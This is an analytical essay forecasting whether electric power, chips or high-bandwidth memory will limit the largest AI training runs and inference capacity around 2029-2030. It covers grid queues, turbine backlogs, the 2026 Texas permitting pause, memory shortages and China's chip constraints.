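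The 2024 study underestimated the growth of AI power capacity in the United States. It projected that US capacity would rise 47% a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW by 2030, which gives 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that running all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), assumes that about half of the world's AI capacity is American, which would put the United States at around 15 GW at the end of 2025.

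Part of this gap arises because the newer estimate counts every chip sold, whether or not it has been installed. If 40% of the chips were not yet installed, which would fit a delay of two quarters, the American figure would fall to 9 GW, still well above the projection. The starting point is also uncertain. In August 2025, EPRI assumed that AI capacity was 10 GW worldwide, a third of Epoch AI's figure for the end of that year. Growth during the year can explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

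The range of 1 to 5 GW for a single campus also looks low. Amazon's New Carlisle site passed 1 GW in 2026. The record for power capacity at a single campus has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace it would pass 5 GW in late 2028.

For chips, the median estimate so far looks low. If one run used 26% of the world's chips, a run with 100 million H100-equivalents would require a world total of about 385 million. Epoch AI estimated that the total was 20 million at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow 1.8 times a year to reach 385 million by the end of 2030, or 2.1 times a year to reach it by the start of 2030. *AI in 2030* estimated recent growth at 2.3 times a year, though the memory shortage could slow it.

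Training runs kept up with the trend at first. The largest known runs in August 2024 were around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so fourfold growth would have brought them to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year later. Grok 4's training run was already more than twice that size. There is less public evidence about 2026.

Forecasts of the power needed have changed too, but by less than it seems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the largest training runs of 2030 at 1 to 5 GW, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 4 to 16 GW. The two ranges may measure different things. The 2025 edition cites no source for its range, which is identical to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the power a single campus could supply. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the power needed for a training run that stayed on trend was 6 GW, which is within the 2026 range.

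The figure of 4 to 16 GW comes from the EPRI white paper, on which Epoch AI collaborated. It uses a simple relationship:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency).

With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, power grows 2.9-fold a year if runs get 10% longer and efficiency improves 33% annually, or 2.3-fold if runs get 20% longer and efficiency improves 52%. The white paper's simulation produced a range of 2.2- to 2.9-fold, starting from about 100 megawatts in early 2025. The higher starting point accounts for much of the increase since 2024. Llama 3.1's 27 megawatts would have grown to about 65 in a year at the pace Epoch AI then expected, but xAI's cluster for Grok 3 had a peak capacity of about 150.

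*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer will use 9 GW in 2030, assuming the power demand of leading systems keeps doubling every year. This falls within the forecast of 4 to 16 GW, but it is only weak confirmation because both forecasts extrapolate from the same few years of rapid growth.

Neither forecast shows that developers could get that much power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that American construction will probably support runs of about 10 GW, and that energy is therefore unlikely to stop the growth of training compute before 2030. Its own range of 4 to 16 GW justifies less confidence. If those figures are the 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-three chance that a run that continued the trend would need more than 10 GW. EPRI did not model supply limits in detail, and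 considered it unclear whether 10 GW runs would be possible by 2030, even across several sites.

The ranking of power as a tighter limit than chips is now also doubtful. By December 2025 Epoch AI was arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought, and around the same time it warned about high-bandwidth memory. Neither judgement shows which resource will be the tightest limit in 2030, but Epoch AI would probably need a better reason than the 2024 calculation to put power first today.

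## Forecasting electric power

A data centre can use only the power that reaches its site, and it needs that power when its chips are ready. When xAI's Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid. Instead of waiting for a bigger connection, the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Debates about AI and electricity often compare countries' total power generation. For example, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) reports that China added more than 400 gigawatts of power to its grid in 2024, while the United States added several dozen. These totals don't show how much power a particular site can get, or when.

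Other parts of the same grid can have plenty of spare power. Engineers build grids to meet demand in the few hours a year when it peaks, and in Texas 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024.

The quantity to forecast is therefore the power available to the chips at a given site by a given date. This is the smallest of three amounts: what the grid connection and any on-site generators can supply, what the site's transformers and cables can carry, and what the authorities allow the operator to use.

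### How long each step takes

Before a new site can connect to the grid, the grid operator carries out a study, simulating how the network would perform with the site at peak demand and estimating the cost of any upgrades. If the developer accepts the cost, the two sides eventually sign an agreement and the utility builds the upgrades. When one project drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for projects behind it in the queue. Data centres and power stations wait in separate queues that work in much the same way, and S&P Global reports very long waits for connections in the most popular places.

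The site also needs transformers to lower the grid's high voltage to a level the equipment can use. Developers who can't wait for a grid connection can generate their own power, usually with gas turbines. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) compares small "simple-cycle" turbines, which are quick to install, with large "combined-cycle" ones, which take longer to install but are usually cheaper. Waits for large turbines have grown since then, judging by MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026), a December report on one of the three biggest manufacturers.

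| Step | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection in key US markets | 6 years or more | S&P Global |
| Grid connection for a US power station | 55 months (median in 2023), up from under 20 in 2005 | Works in Progress |
| New US transmission line | over 10 years on average | Anthropic |
| Transformers and circuit breakers from US makers | about 3 years (mid-2025) | Anthropic |
| Small gas turbine, order to operation | 18–24 months (late 2025) | Epoch AI |
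| Large gas turbine, order to operation | 36–48 months (late 2025) | Epoch AI |
| New turbine order from GE Vernova | delivery in 2030 or later (December 2026) | MarketBeat |
| Off-grid solar with gas backup | 2–4 years, including permits | Epoch AI |
| US environmental and zoning permits | often several years, compared with 3–6 months in China | Anthropic |

Batteries are easier to get. Texas had almost none on its grid in 2020 and 8.6 GW by October 2025. They store power rather than generate it, but they can supply a site during the hours when the grid is short of power or the sun is down. Local consent has no standard lead time, because a community may agree immediately or not at all.

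Some steps can run at the same time, so adding up the times in the table would greatly overstate the wait. Suppose permits take one year and construction another two, transformers take three years, and a grid connection takes six. A developer who starts everything except construction on the first day can open the site after six years. If on-site turbines replace the grid connection and arrive within two years, the site can open after three. If the turbines take four years, it can open after four, and faster permits or transformers wouldn't help.

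### The dispute over whether power limits the United States

Maryam Khan Cope argues in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, that "power supply, not silicon" now limits how quickly companies can add computing capacity. Her "Watt's Law" holds that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, which she measures in tokens per joule.

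The multiplication doesn't show that power is the limit. Output equals power times output per unit of power whether power is scarce or plentiful. It also equals the number of chips times output per chip, so the same reasoning would make chips the limit. Cope's better evidence comes from the industry. ASML has told investors that energy use could limit training, and she also points to long waits for grid connections and shortages of transformers. Executives may have their own reasons to blame electricity, though. A speaker on Latitude Media's *Who benefits from the AI power bottleneck?* had no doubt that the bottleneck was real but warned that it could become a "comfortable scapegoat".

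In a 2025 paper, Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. If a handful of American competitors did the same, training would need 20 to 25 GW in total. Many forecasters expected serving users to take at least as much again. From this and other published estimates, Anthropic estimated that the United States would need at least 50 GW for AI by 2028. Capacity was roughly 15 GW at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow about 50% a year to reach 50 GW by the end of 2028.

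Anthropic expected a shortage because of the timetable. Construction can take up to two years, so a data centre that opens in 2028 needs its permits by 2026, and many permits take years. Anthropic wrote the paper to persuade the government to speed up approvals, which gave it a reason to stress the danger. But the paper also said that the United States had ample ways to meet the demand.

Epoch AI thinks getting power will probably delay data centre construction by months, not years. It argues that American generation stayed flat for decades because demand did. If customers had wanted more power than companies could supply, prices should have risen, but they barely moved in twenty years after adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI assumes that AI might need 100 GW in the United States by 2030 and lists what could supply it. The main turbine makers plan to build more than 200 GW worldwide by then.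 Solar installations at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW in five years, or about 40 GW for data centres after allowing for nights and clouds. The existing grid could supply 76 GW or more if data centres reduced their use at peak times.

American customers accounted for 20% to 40% of the turbine makers' revenue. If they got the same share of 200 GW of turbines, and planners could count on 80% of that capacity at peak demand, gas would add 32 to 64 GW. Solar would bring the total to 72 to 104 GW for the whole country, including factories, homes and electric cars. Data centres could reach 100 GW only if they outbid other customers, reduced their use at peaks on a scale nobody has tried, or got manufacturers to build more.

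### How much expensive power adds to the bill

Epoch AI argues that AI companies can afford to outbid almost anyone for power, because the chips in leading data centres cost roughly ten times as much as the power.

A rough calculation gives a similar ratio. A 1 GW data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, half the average American household rate, the electricity costs $0.7 billion. The data centre costs about $30 billion, or $6 billion a year when spread over five years. This is a slight overestimate, because buildings last longer than chips. Electricity is then about a tenth of the total annual cost of $6.7 billion.

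If the price of electricity tripled, the annual cost would rise by 21%, to $8.1 billion. A company with a fixed budget could afford 17% less computing, which would slow it down but not come close to stopping it.

Waiting for power usually costs more than overpaying for it. If the data centre is finished and full of chips, a year without power wastes about $6 billion of equipment life, while paying triple the usual price for a year's power costs an extra $1.4 billion. The expensive power is therefore worth buying even if avoiding a one-year delay means paying for four years of it. This explains why xAI rented turbines and was willing to take apart a gas plant overseas and import it.

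### Queues that money does not shorten

The calculation shows what developers would pay, but they can only buy turbines that manufacturers have available. GE Vernova is taking orders for delivery in 2030, 2031 and 2032. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects that by the end of 2027 the company will be effectively sold out through 2032. SoftBank has ordered slightly less than 8 GW of equipment for a single site in Ohio and has paid more than half the price, but shipments won't rise much until 2028 and 2029.

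Turbine prices have risen by much less than developers could pay. Strazik said that new gas contracts cost 10% to 20% more than comparable ones at the end of 2025. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report, says the average price per kilowatt rose almost 50% between 2025 and 2026. Either increase would matter little to a buyer who could afford to pay triple for electricity. GE Vernova is rationing its turbines mainly by making customers wait.

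More factory capacity will help, but slowly. GE Vernova aims to make 30 GW of gas equipment a year by 2030, up from about 20 GW in 2026. It expects to have installed about 80% of the factory machines for this expansion by the end of 2027, and new machines take another 6 to 12 months to reach full output.

Until then, a developer's main way to get more turbines is to buy another customer's place in the queue. Some places should be available, since data centre operators make up only about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers, according to ServerNews. A utility might accept a large payment to wait two more years, or it might refuse because it has to supply electricity reliably. So far there is little public evidence of how often such deals happen.

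The cost argument is therefore good evidence that high power prices won't stop frontier AI, but weaker evidence that enough power will arrive by a particular date. A new order to GE Vernova would fail the 2029 question's test, which lets a developer pay up to 50% extra, though smaller turbines, solar power or a better site might pass. Power will most likely delay companies that ordered late, but not set a firm limit on the country as a whole. The orders each developer had placed by late 2026 are a better guide to its power supply at the end of 2029 than its willingness to pay.

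### Discounting announced capacity

Forecasters who add up planned data centres can easily overestimate how much power the industry will use. In Britain, for example, contracted demand in the connection queue rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. Data centres accounted for about 73 GW of the total, in roughly 315 projects, while the whole country's peak demand in 2025 was 45 GW. Nearly all of the increase in the queue was on the high-voltage transmission network, where requests grew from 17 to 97 GW (Ofgem 2025).

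Developers had good reason to join the queue even if they might never build, because a place was cheap to get and keep and could become very valuable if a tenant appeared. National Law Review's *The New Race for Power* compares it to a free call option, a right to buy something later that costs nothing today. Some owners of other projects wanted the same option, and between May 2024 and August 2025 they switched the requests for at least 9 GW of transmission projects from battery storage to data centres, according to Mondaq's *Ofgem's Proposed Data Centre Connection Reforms* (2026).

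Duplicate requests add to the total. A company that wants one 300-megawatt data centre may apply in five places and build wherever it gets the earliest date. The queues then include 1,500 megawatts of requests, of which at most 300 will be built. Longer queues increase the duplication because they give developers more reason to apply early and in several places.

Ofgem has proposed a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, which a developer would get back when the data centre connects but lose if it drops out. A 100-megawatt project would pay at least £23.75 million. For a developer with only a 10% chance of finding a tenant, risking that sum makes sense only if success is worth more than about £214 million. With a 50% chance, the threshold falls to £23.75 million. The fee should therefore drive out mostly the weakest projects, which would make the remaining queue a better guide to future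 demand.

Many queued projects are never built. Works in Progress reports that developers in the United States eventually withdrew 72% of the connection requests they had made since 2000. At most 28% succeeded, and probably fewer, because some requests are probably still waiting. These requests seem to be mainly for power stations, so they are only a rough guide to data centres. In Britain, the grid operator found 71 data centres that had both a financial commitment and a final decision to invest. Their demand totals about 20 GW, or 27% of Ofgem's 73 GW.

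Texas has sorted its requests in more detail. ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, had more than 474 GW of requests in August 2026, about 90% of them from data centres. Its record demand was a little over 90 GW. In September it divided projects into tiers for Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users, as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* describes. A forecaster can give each tier its own chance of completion, as in the illustrative guesses below.

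| ERCOT tier | Projects | Requested GW | Assumed chance of completion | Expected GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base load (top tier) | 204 | 66.4 | 70% | 46.5 |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 | 30% | 38.4 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 | 5% | 15.1 |
| Total | 735 | 496.5 | 20% | 100 |

The result, 100 GW or a fifth of the requests, is the amount that would eventually be built. If 40% of it were ready by the end of 2029, the forecast for that date would be 40 GW. Combining Texas with other states would also require counting projects that appear in several queues only once.

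Forecasts should discount grid connection dates even for the strongest projects. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) cites Ofgem figures showing that Britain promised 340 projects a protected connection date, but 210 will have the date or the connection point changed. Clearing out a queue can also make dates earlier. Ofgem says its wider reforms have sped up 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years.

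### Getting around a local limit

When a developer spreads a training run over several sites, each site processes a different part of each data batch and calculates how the model's weights should change. The sites then exchange and average these changes so they all continue with the same model. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would need about 0.8 GW, less than New Carlisle already has.

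The distance between sites slows training less than the amount of data they exchange. Light takes about 15 milliseconds to cross 3,000 kilometres of optical fibre. But if the model has 5 trillion weights and the change to each takes 2 bytes, a site has to send 10 terabytes at every exchange, which would take 8 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits a second. If the chips compute for a minute between exchanges, waiting for the network would lengthen the run by at most 13%.

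Spreading a training run across several sites lets the developer use smaller amounts of spare power, and a delay at one site shrinks the run instead of stopping it. But it doesn't reduce the total power the run needs, and each site needs its own permits and equipment orders. Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they turn to this approach. The think tank IFP likewise sees on-site generation as the most practical route to 5 GW clusters.

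Data centres could also use less power when the grid is busiest. A study cited by Epoch AI found that if they cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, the American grid could accommodate about 76 GW of data centres without new power stations. The cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours a year. A 1% cut would make room for 126 GW. On the figures above, losing 0.25% of a 1 GW data centre's work costs about $15 million a year, far less than a year's delay would cost.

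Training runs already have to recover when chips fail, so operators know how to pause them. They can also send some users' requests to regions with more power. Google has agreed to use less power at times of peak demand in Indiana and Tennessee. But technology companies objected when PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed making such cuts compulsory if too few data centres volunteered. Epoch AI has doubts about relying on an untested method for close to 100 GW. A flexible data centre also still needs a physical grid connection, so the method helps most where the wires exist and only peak capacity is short.

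### Limits set by politics

Texas had been one of the easier places to connect to the grid. ERCOT handled new power stations faster than any other American grid operator, and the state had welcomed OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene. But in 2026 residents increasingly opposed data centres because of their effects on water supplies, air pollution and grid reliability.

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the ERCOT grid. The same day, ERCOT suspended Batch Zero and stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Projects that relied entirely on their own generators seemed to be exempt, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits (National Law Review, *Texas Governor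 Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The regulator issues the air pollution permits that gas turbines generally need, so this order probably blocked on-site generation, the main way around the ERCOT suspension.

The permit halt lasted eight weeks. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November, and by 16 November the regulator was issuing permits again. One of the first went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. As of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had also resumed approving connections, although news reports said Texas had lifted its freeze. ERCOT was due to report on the audit by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners planned to discuss the findings a week later.

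Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January 2027. She campaigned on keeping data centre approvals paused until the legislature passes stricter laws, which could take much longer than an audit. A political pause affects every project in a state at once, so a forecaster can't treat delays at Texan sites as independent. The estimate above of 40 GW for the end of 2029 doesn't account for a moratorium, and a year-long one would reduce it considerably.

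## Forecasting chips and memory

The 2024 ceilings treated chips as one resource, but the parts of an AI chip differ in how many firms make them and how quickly those firms can expand production. A forecaster who expects chips to limit training in 2029 should therefore name the part they expect to be scarce.

### The parts and their suppliers

Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large processors with eight stacks of HBM, as Epoch AI explains in a report on Huawei. Advanced packaging mounts them side by side on an interposer, a layer of silicon with thousands of tiny wires. The package rests on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the server. Lithography machines print the processors' circuits onto wafers, discs of silicon that the factory cuts into chips.

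| Part | Main suppliers | Approximate time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC, for nearly all AI chips | 2–3 years or more |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML only | over a year from order to delivery |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and a few smaller rivals | 1–2 years |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | several years for a new factory |
| Substrates | several firms, mostly in Japan and Taiwan, but Ajinomoto makes nearly all the insulating film | about 2 years |

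TSMC and the memory makers all buy ASML's most advanced machines, so a shortage of those machines could limit the supply of both processors and memory. A forecaster who treated the two shortages as independent would underestimate the risk of their happening together.

### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the scarce input in 2023. That September, TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said the company could meet only about 80% of its customers' packaging needs and would take about a year and a half to catch up. TSMC then set out to double its packaging capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. Packaging remained scarce well into 2025, but by the end of that year Epoch AI considered HBM the tighter constraint.

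Memory makers had not expanded in the same way, because in 2023 they were losing money. Sales of phones and computers had slumped after the pandemic, and memory prices collapsed. SK Hynix reported an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won for the year (around $6 billion), and Samsung's chip division lost nearly twice as much. Both companies and Micron cut production, and SK Hynix roughly halved its investment. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Factories the companies decided not to build in 2023 were therefore missing in 2025 and 2026.

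Demand recovered quickly, and world memory sales rose by nearly 79% in 2024 to $165 billion, which implies about $92 billion in 2023. Much of the growth came from HBM, which manufacturers make from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Micron said in 2024 that HBM took about three times as much wafer area as standard DRAM for the same amount of storage. A manufacturer that moves wafers from standard DRAM to HBM therefore gains only about 3.3 units of HBM for every 10 units of standard memory it gives up. Making more HBM for AI customers reduces the total amount of memory the industry can make until it builds more factories.

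Memory prices rose sharply in the autumn of 2025. Burch (2026) reports in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*, written for the investment firm Contrary, that Micron raised its prices by 30% in September. By early December, manufacturers and their customers had three weeks' supply of DRAM, down from 9.5 weeks in July. By February 2026, DRAM prices had risen by more than 600%. Much of that rise was on the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery, so the figure overstates the increase for large customers with long contracts.

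OpenAI added to the alarm about memory supply in October 2025, when it agreed deals with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers a month. CSIS puts this at roughly 40% of world DRAM output. But a South Korean presidential adviser said that quantity was for 2029, and Burch estimates that the two manufacturers together could make only about 1.3 million wafers a month in February 2026. The deals could hardly have taken 40% of world output off the market in 2025, though news of them gave other buyers good reason to stock up.

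Burch also suggests that OpenAI may be buying excess memory to prevent people from running AI models on their own devices. There is no direct evidence of this, and Burch accepts that the simplest explanation is that OpenAI is securing supplies early.

### What the shortage did to AI companies

So far, the memory shortage seems to have hurt other industries more than AI developers. Samsung moved production from storage chips to DRAM, and Micron decided to close its consumer memory business to supply larger customers. In June 2026, American carmakers, retailers and makers of medical devices were among the groups asking the Trump administration to address the shortage. Yet the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. AI companies evidently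 outbid most other buyers.

That growth doesn't show that memory had no effect on chip sales, which might have grown even faster with more of it. Companies can also respond to a memory shortage by putting less memory in each chip, which the number of H100-equivalents sold wouldn't reveal. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of its flagship chip for 2027 because memory is expensive and scarce.

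Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC that the whole supply chain was strained and depended on a few suppliers of a few key components, as reported in Financial Express' *Supply chain issues ‘a choke point’ for AI development*. Google designs its own chips but still buys these components. Hassabis said the shortage was limiting "a lot of the deployment", because demand for Google's Gemini models exceeded what the company could serve. He said it also constrained research "a little bit". Researchers need many chips to test a new idea at a scale large enough to see whether it works.

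His quoted remarks are about components in general, though the newspaper presents them mainly as a warning about memory. They also come from a company with an unusually large supply of chips. A smaller developer might have had to cut its research by more than "a little bit" to keep serving customers.

### Who saw the shortage coming

Epoch AI's 2024 scaling study had already named HBM and packaging as current constraints on chip production. By then the warning signs were public. SK Hynix and Micron had said in the spring that they had sold nearly all the HBM they could make through 2025. A forecaster could also have combined the investment cuts of 2023 with the time it takes to build a factory.

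Still, the shortage was hard to predict with confidence. In September 2024, analysts at Morgan Stanley predicted an oversupply of HBM in 2025 and downgraded SK Hynix. Memory makers had gone through many cycles of shortage and glut, so another glut was a reasonable guess. Epoch AI's warning covered only HBM, a specialised product, but the shortage spread to the memory in ordinary computers.

Inventories gave a later and more ambiguous signal. Burch reports that DRAM inventories were 80% lower in December 2025 than a year earlier, which suggests that companies held about 15 weeks' supply at the end of 2024. If so, inventories had fallen by more than a third by July 2025, two months before the big price rises. But uncertainty over US tariffs had led companies to order less safety stock that summer, so a forecaster could have attributed the fall to caution.

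### When supply might catch up

SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2028 and has orders for everything it can make through the end of 2027, according to Burch. A large new SK Hynix factory is due to open in February 2027, but new factories take time to reach full output. CSIS cites industry forecasts of a shortage through at least 2027.

Memory makers have an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers who expect one will sign longer contracts at higher prices. But investors with money at stake made worse forecasts than the memory makers did. In February 2026, Burch read the share prices of companies that buy memory as implying that supply would return to normal within one or two quarters. The trade groups' appeal in June suggests that it hadn't.

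The most useful evidence for forecasting the end of 2029 is how much memory makers commit to invest in 2026 and 2027. They now have high profits and full order books, so they will probably build much more than they did after 2023. Memory is therefore less likely to be the tightest limit in 2029 than it was in 2026. The main risk to this forecast is that manufacturers who remember the losses of 2023 will hold back investment again.

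### Calculating whether processors or memory limit inference

Both the capacity and the speed of a chip's memory can limit how many users it can serve. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows how to work out which of the two matters more. Its example is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with 1 trillion weights. Each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000.

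The rack first processes the whole prompt at once and stores the results in a cache to avoid repeating the work. It then produces the answer one token at a time. For every token, it has to move all the model's weights and each user's cache from memory to the processors.

At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes 0.868 milliseconds, and reading them 1,000 times takes 868. All users share this time, because the rack works on their answers together. Reading each user's own cache adds about 0.5 milliseconds per answer. With U users, the total is therefore

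data-moving time ≈ 869 + 0.5U milliseconds.

The computing time depends much more on the number of users. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its weights for any one token, with two operations for each. An 8,000-token prompt thus requires about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, which take the rack 0.7 milliseconds at its full speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁷ a second. Relating each token to the ones before it, a step called attention, brings this to about 1 millisecond. Producing the answer adds another 0.5, so

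computing time ≈ 1.5U milliseconds.

The rack can compute and move data at the same time, for example by processing new prompts while it reads weights for answers in progress. The time it needs is therefore the larger of the compute time and the data-movement time. These are equal when 1.5U = 869 + 0.5U, or at about 870 users.

| Users at once | Data-moving time | Computing time | Limit | Output tokens per second |
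|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 ms | 150 ms | memory speed | 109,000 |
| 400 | 1,069 ms | 600 ms | memory speed | 374,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | both | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,869 ms | 3,000 ms | processors | 667,000 |

Up to about 870 users, memory speed limits the rack's total output, so faster processors would add nothing. Beyond that, processor speed is the limit, and adding users only makes each person wait longer. Longer prompts lower this threshold because the computing needed for attention grows with the square of prompt length. For prompts of 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI puts the threshold at about 130 users.

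These switching points are sensitive to the assumed computing time and hardware speeds. The article elsewhere puts the computing time needed to produce an answer at 0.3 milliseconds instead of 0.5, which would move the switch from 870 users to about 1,090. Real racks also fall short of their rated speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, processors reached about 65% of their rated speed and memory only 30%. Applying those percentages to the equations above moves the switch to roughly 4,500 users.

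Speculative decoding, a common technique, has the opposite effect. A small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model reads its weights less often. If this cuts data-moving time to a third, the switch happens at about 550 users instead of 4,500.

### Why agentic work depends on memory

An AI agent working on a long task keeps adding to the same conversation. Most of its prompt is already in the cache, so the rack skips most of the prompt computation but still has to read the cache for every new token. Without prompt processing, computing in the 8,000-token example takes at most 0.5U milliseconds, while moving the data still takes 869 + 0.5U milliseconds, so memory speed is the limit for any number of users.

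The cache can also fill the memory. Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes of cache per token, so a conversation of 262,000 tokens takes about 9 gigabytes. The rack's 13.4 terabytes of HBM have room for the model and about 1,400 such conversations. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, notes that operators have to move part of the cache to slower memory or storage drives when conversations are long.

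This helps explain why agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Jason Li calculated the agentic figure in the Epoch AI analysis *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, using an index that assumes conversations with 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones.

According to the Russian trade report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), most of the gain came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provided about 73% of agentic capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of peak computing power. On Li's index, one GB300, a Blackwell chip, can do as much agentic work as eight older H200s.

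The 90% range for the increase was 4.2 to 5.1 times, but it covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold. When Epoch AI tested a GB300 with the model Kimi K3, the chip achieved about half the speed the index predicted. The growth rate could still be right if older chips fall short by a similar proportion.

Epoch AI expects growth in agentic capacity to slow. Nvidia's next generation of chips should improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, not 8. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year if additions grow more slowly than that. Extending the 4.6-fold rate to 2029 would mean treating one unusually good generation of chips as a trend.

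### Supply and demand for tokens

The May 2026 article also estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It counts the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, matching the growth in computing power. Memory speed is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year.

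There is no direct measure of demand, so the article uses substitutes. The number of tokens that Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and the newsletter Exponential View estimates similar growth across all providers. The article concludes that a shortage of computing power "is likely near", if it hasn't already begun. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that this is the view of Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who wrote the article, and not of the organisation.

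The tenfold growth in tokens is weak evidence of a shortage because providers served all of them. If traffic grew tenfold while capacity grew 3.4-fold, companies must have had spare capacity, switched to smaller models or become more efficient. The comparison requires demand for a model of fixed size at a fixed price, which the figures don't measure. Price cuts and new AI features in Google's products also increased the number of tokens.

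The totals don't point to an immediate shortage either. Exponential View's estimate comes to about 5 billion tokens a second, including prompts. If prompts are eight times as long as answers, about 560 million of these are output tokens, or 3% of the 20 billion that the chips could produce. At the growth rates in the article, demand would take just over three years to catch up.

The case for an earlier shortage depends on heavier use. Leading models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and developers need many of their chips for research. Agents also work with much longer prompts. Epoch AI calculates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as employees at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. That could easily exceed the 500 million that the chips could produce with the longest prompts. But the 4 billion figure assumes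 that all these engineers would spend $300 a day, reportedly the most that some Apple engineers are allowed to spend.

A shortage is therefore most likely in agentic work, and the rise in chip rents during 2026 is better evidence of a shortage than the token counts are. If computing power runs short, Epoch AI expects the price of large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Since small models are improving quickly, those users might not notice much difference.

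### China's shortage of chips

The evidence that chips limit AI progress is much clearer for China. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips, HBM and chipmaking equipment to Chinese companies.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. HBM is the main constraint on Huawei's production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. Chinese manufacturers are only starting to produce HBM, and their output is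 enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's chips.

Huawei has adapted its designs to the HBM shortage. About half of its 2026 chips use slower memory that is easier to get and are intended for processing prompts, which requires a lot of computing but relatively little memory speed. Huawei saves its HBM for a version of the chip intended for generating answers.

Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives it about 200 times as much computing power overall. By 2028, the HBM gap should shrink to 11 times while the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, for an overall gap of about 100 times. Huawei's main constraint would then be shifting from memory to processors.

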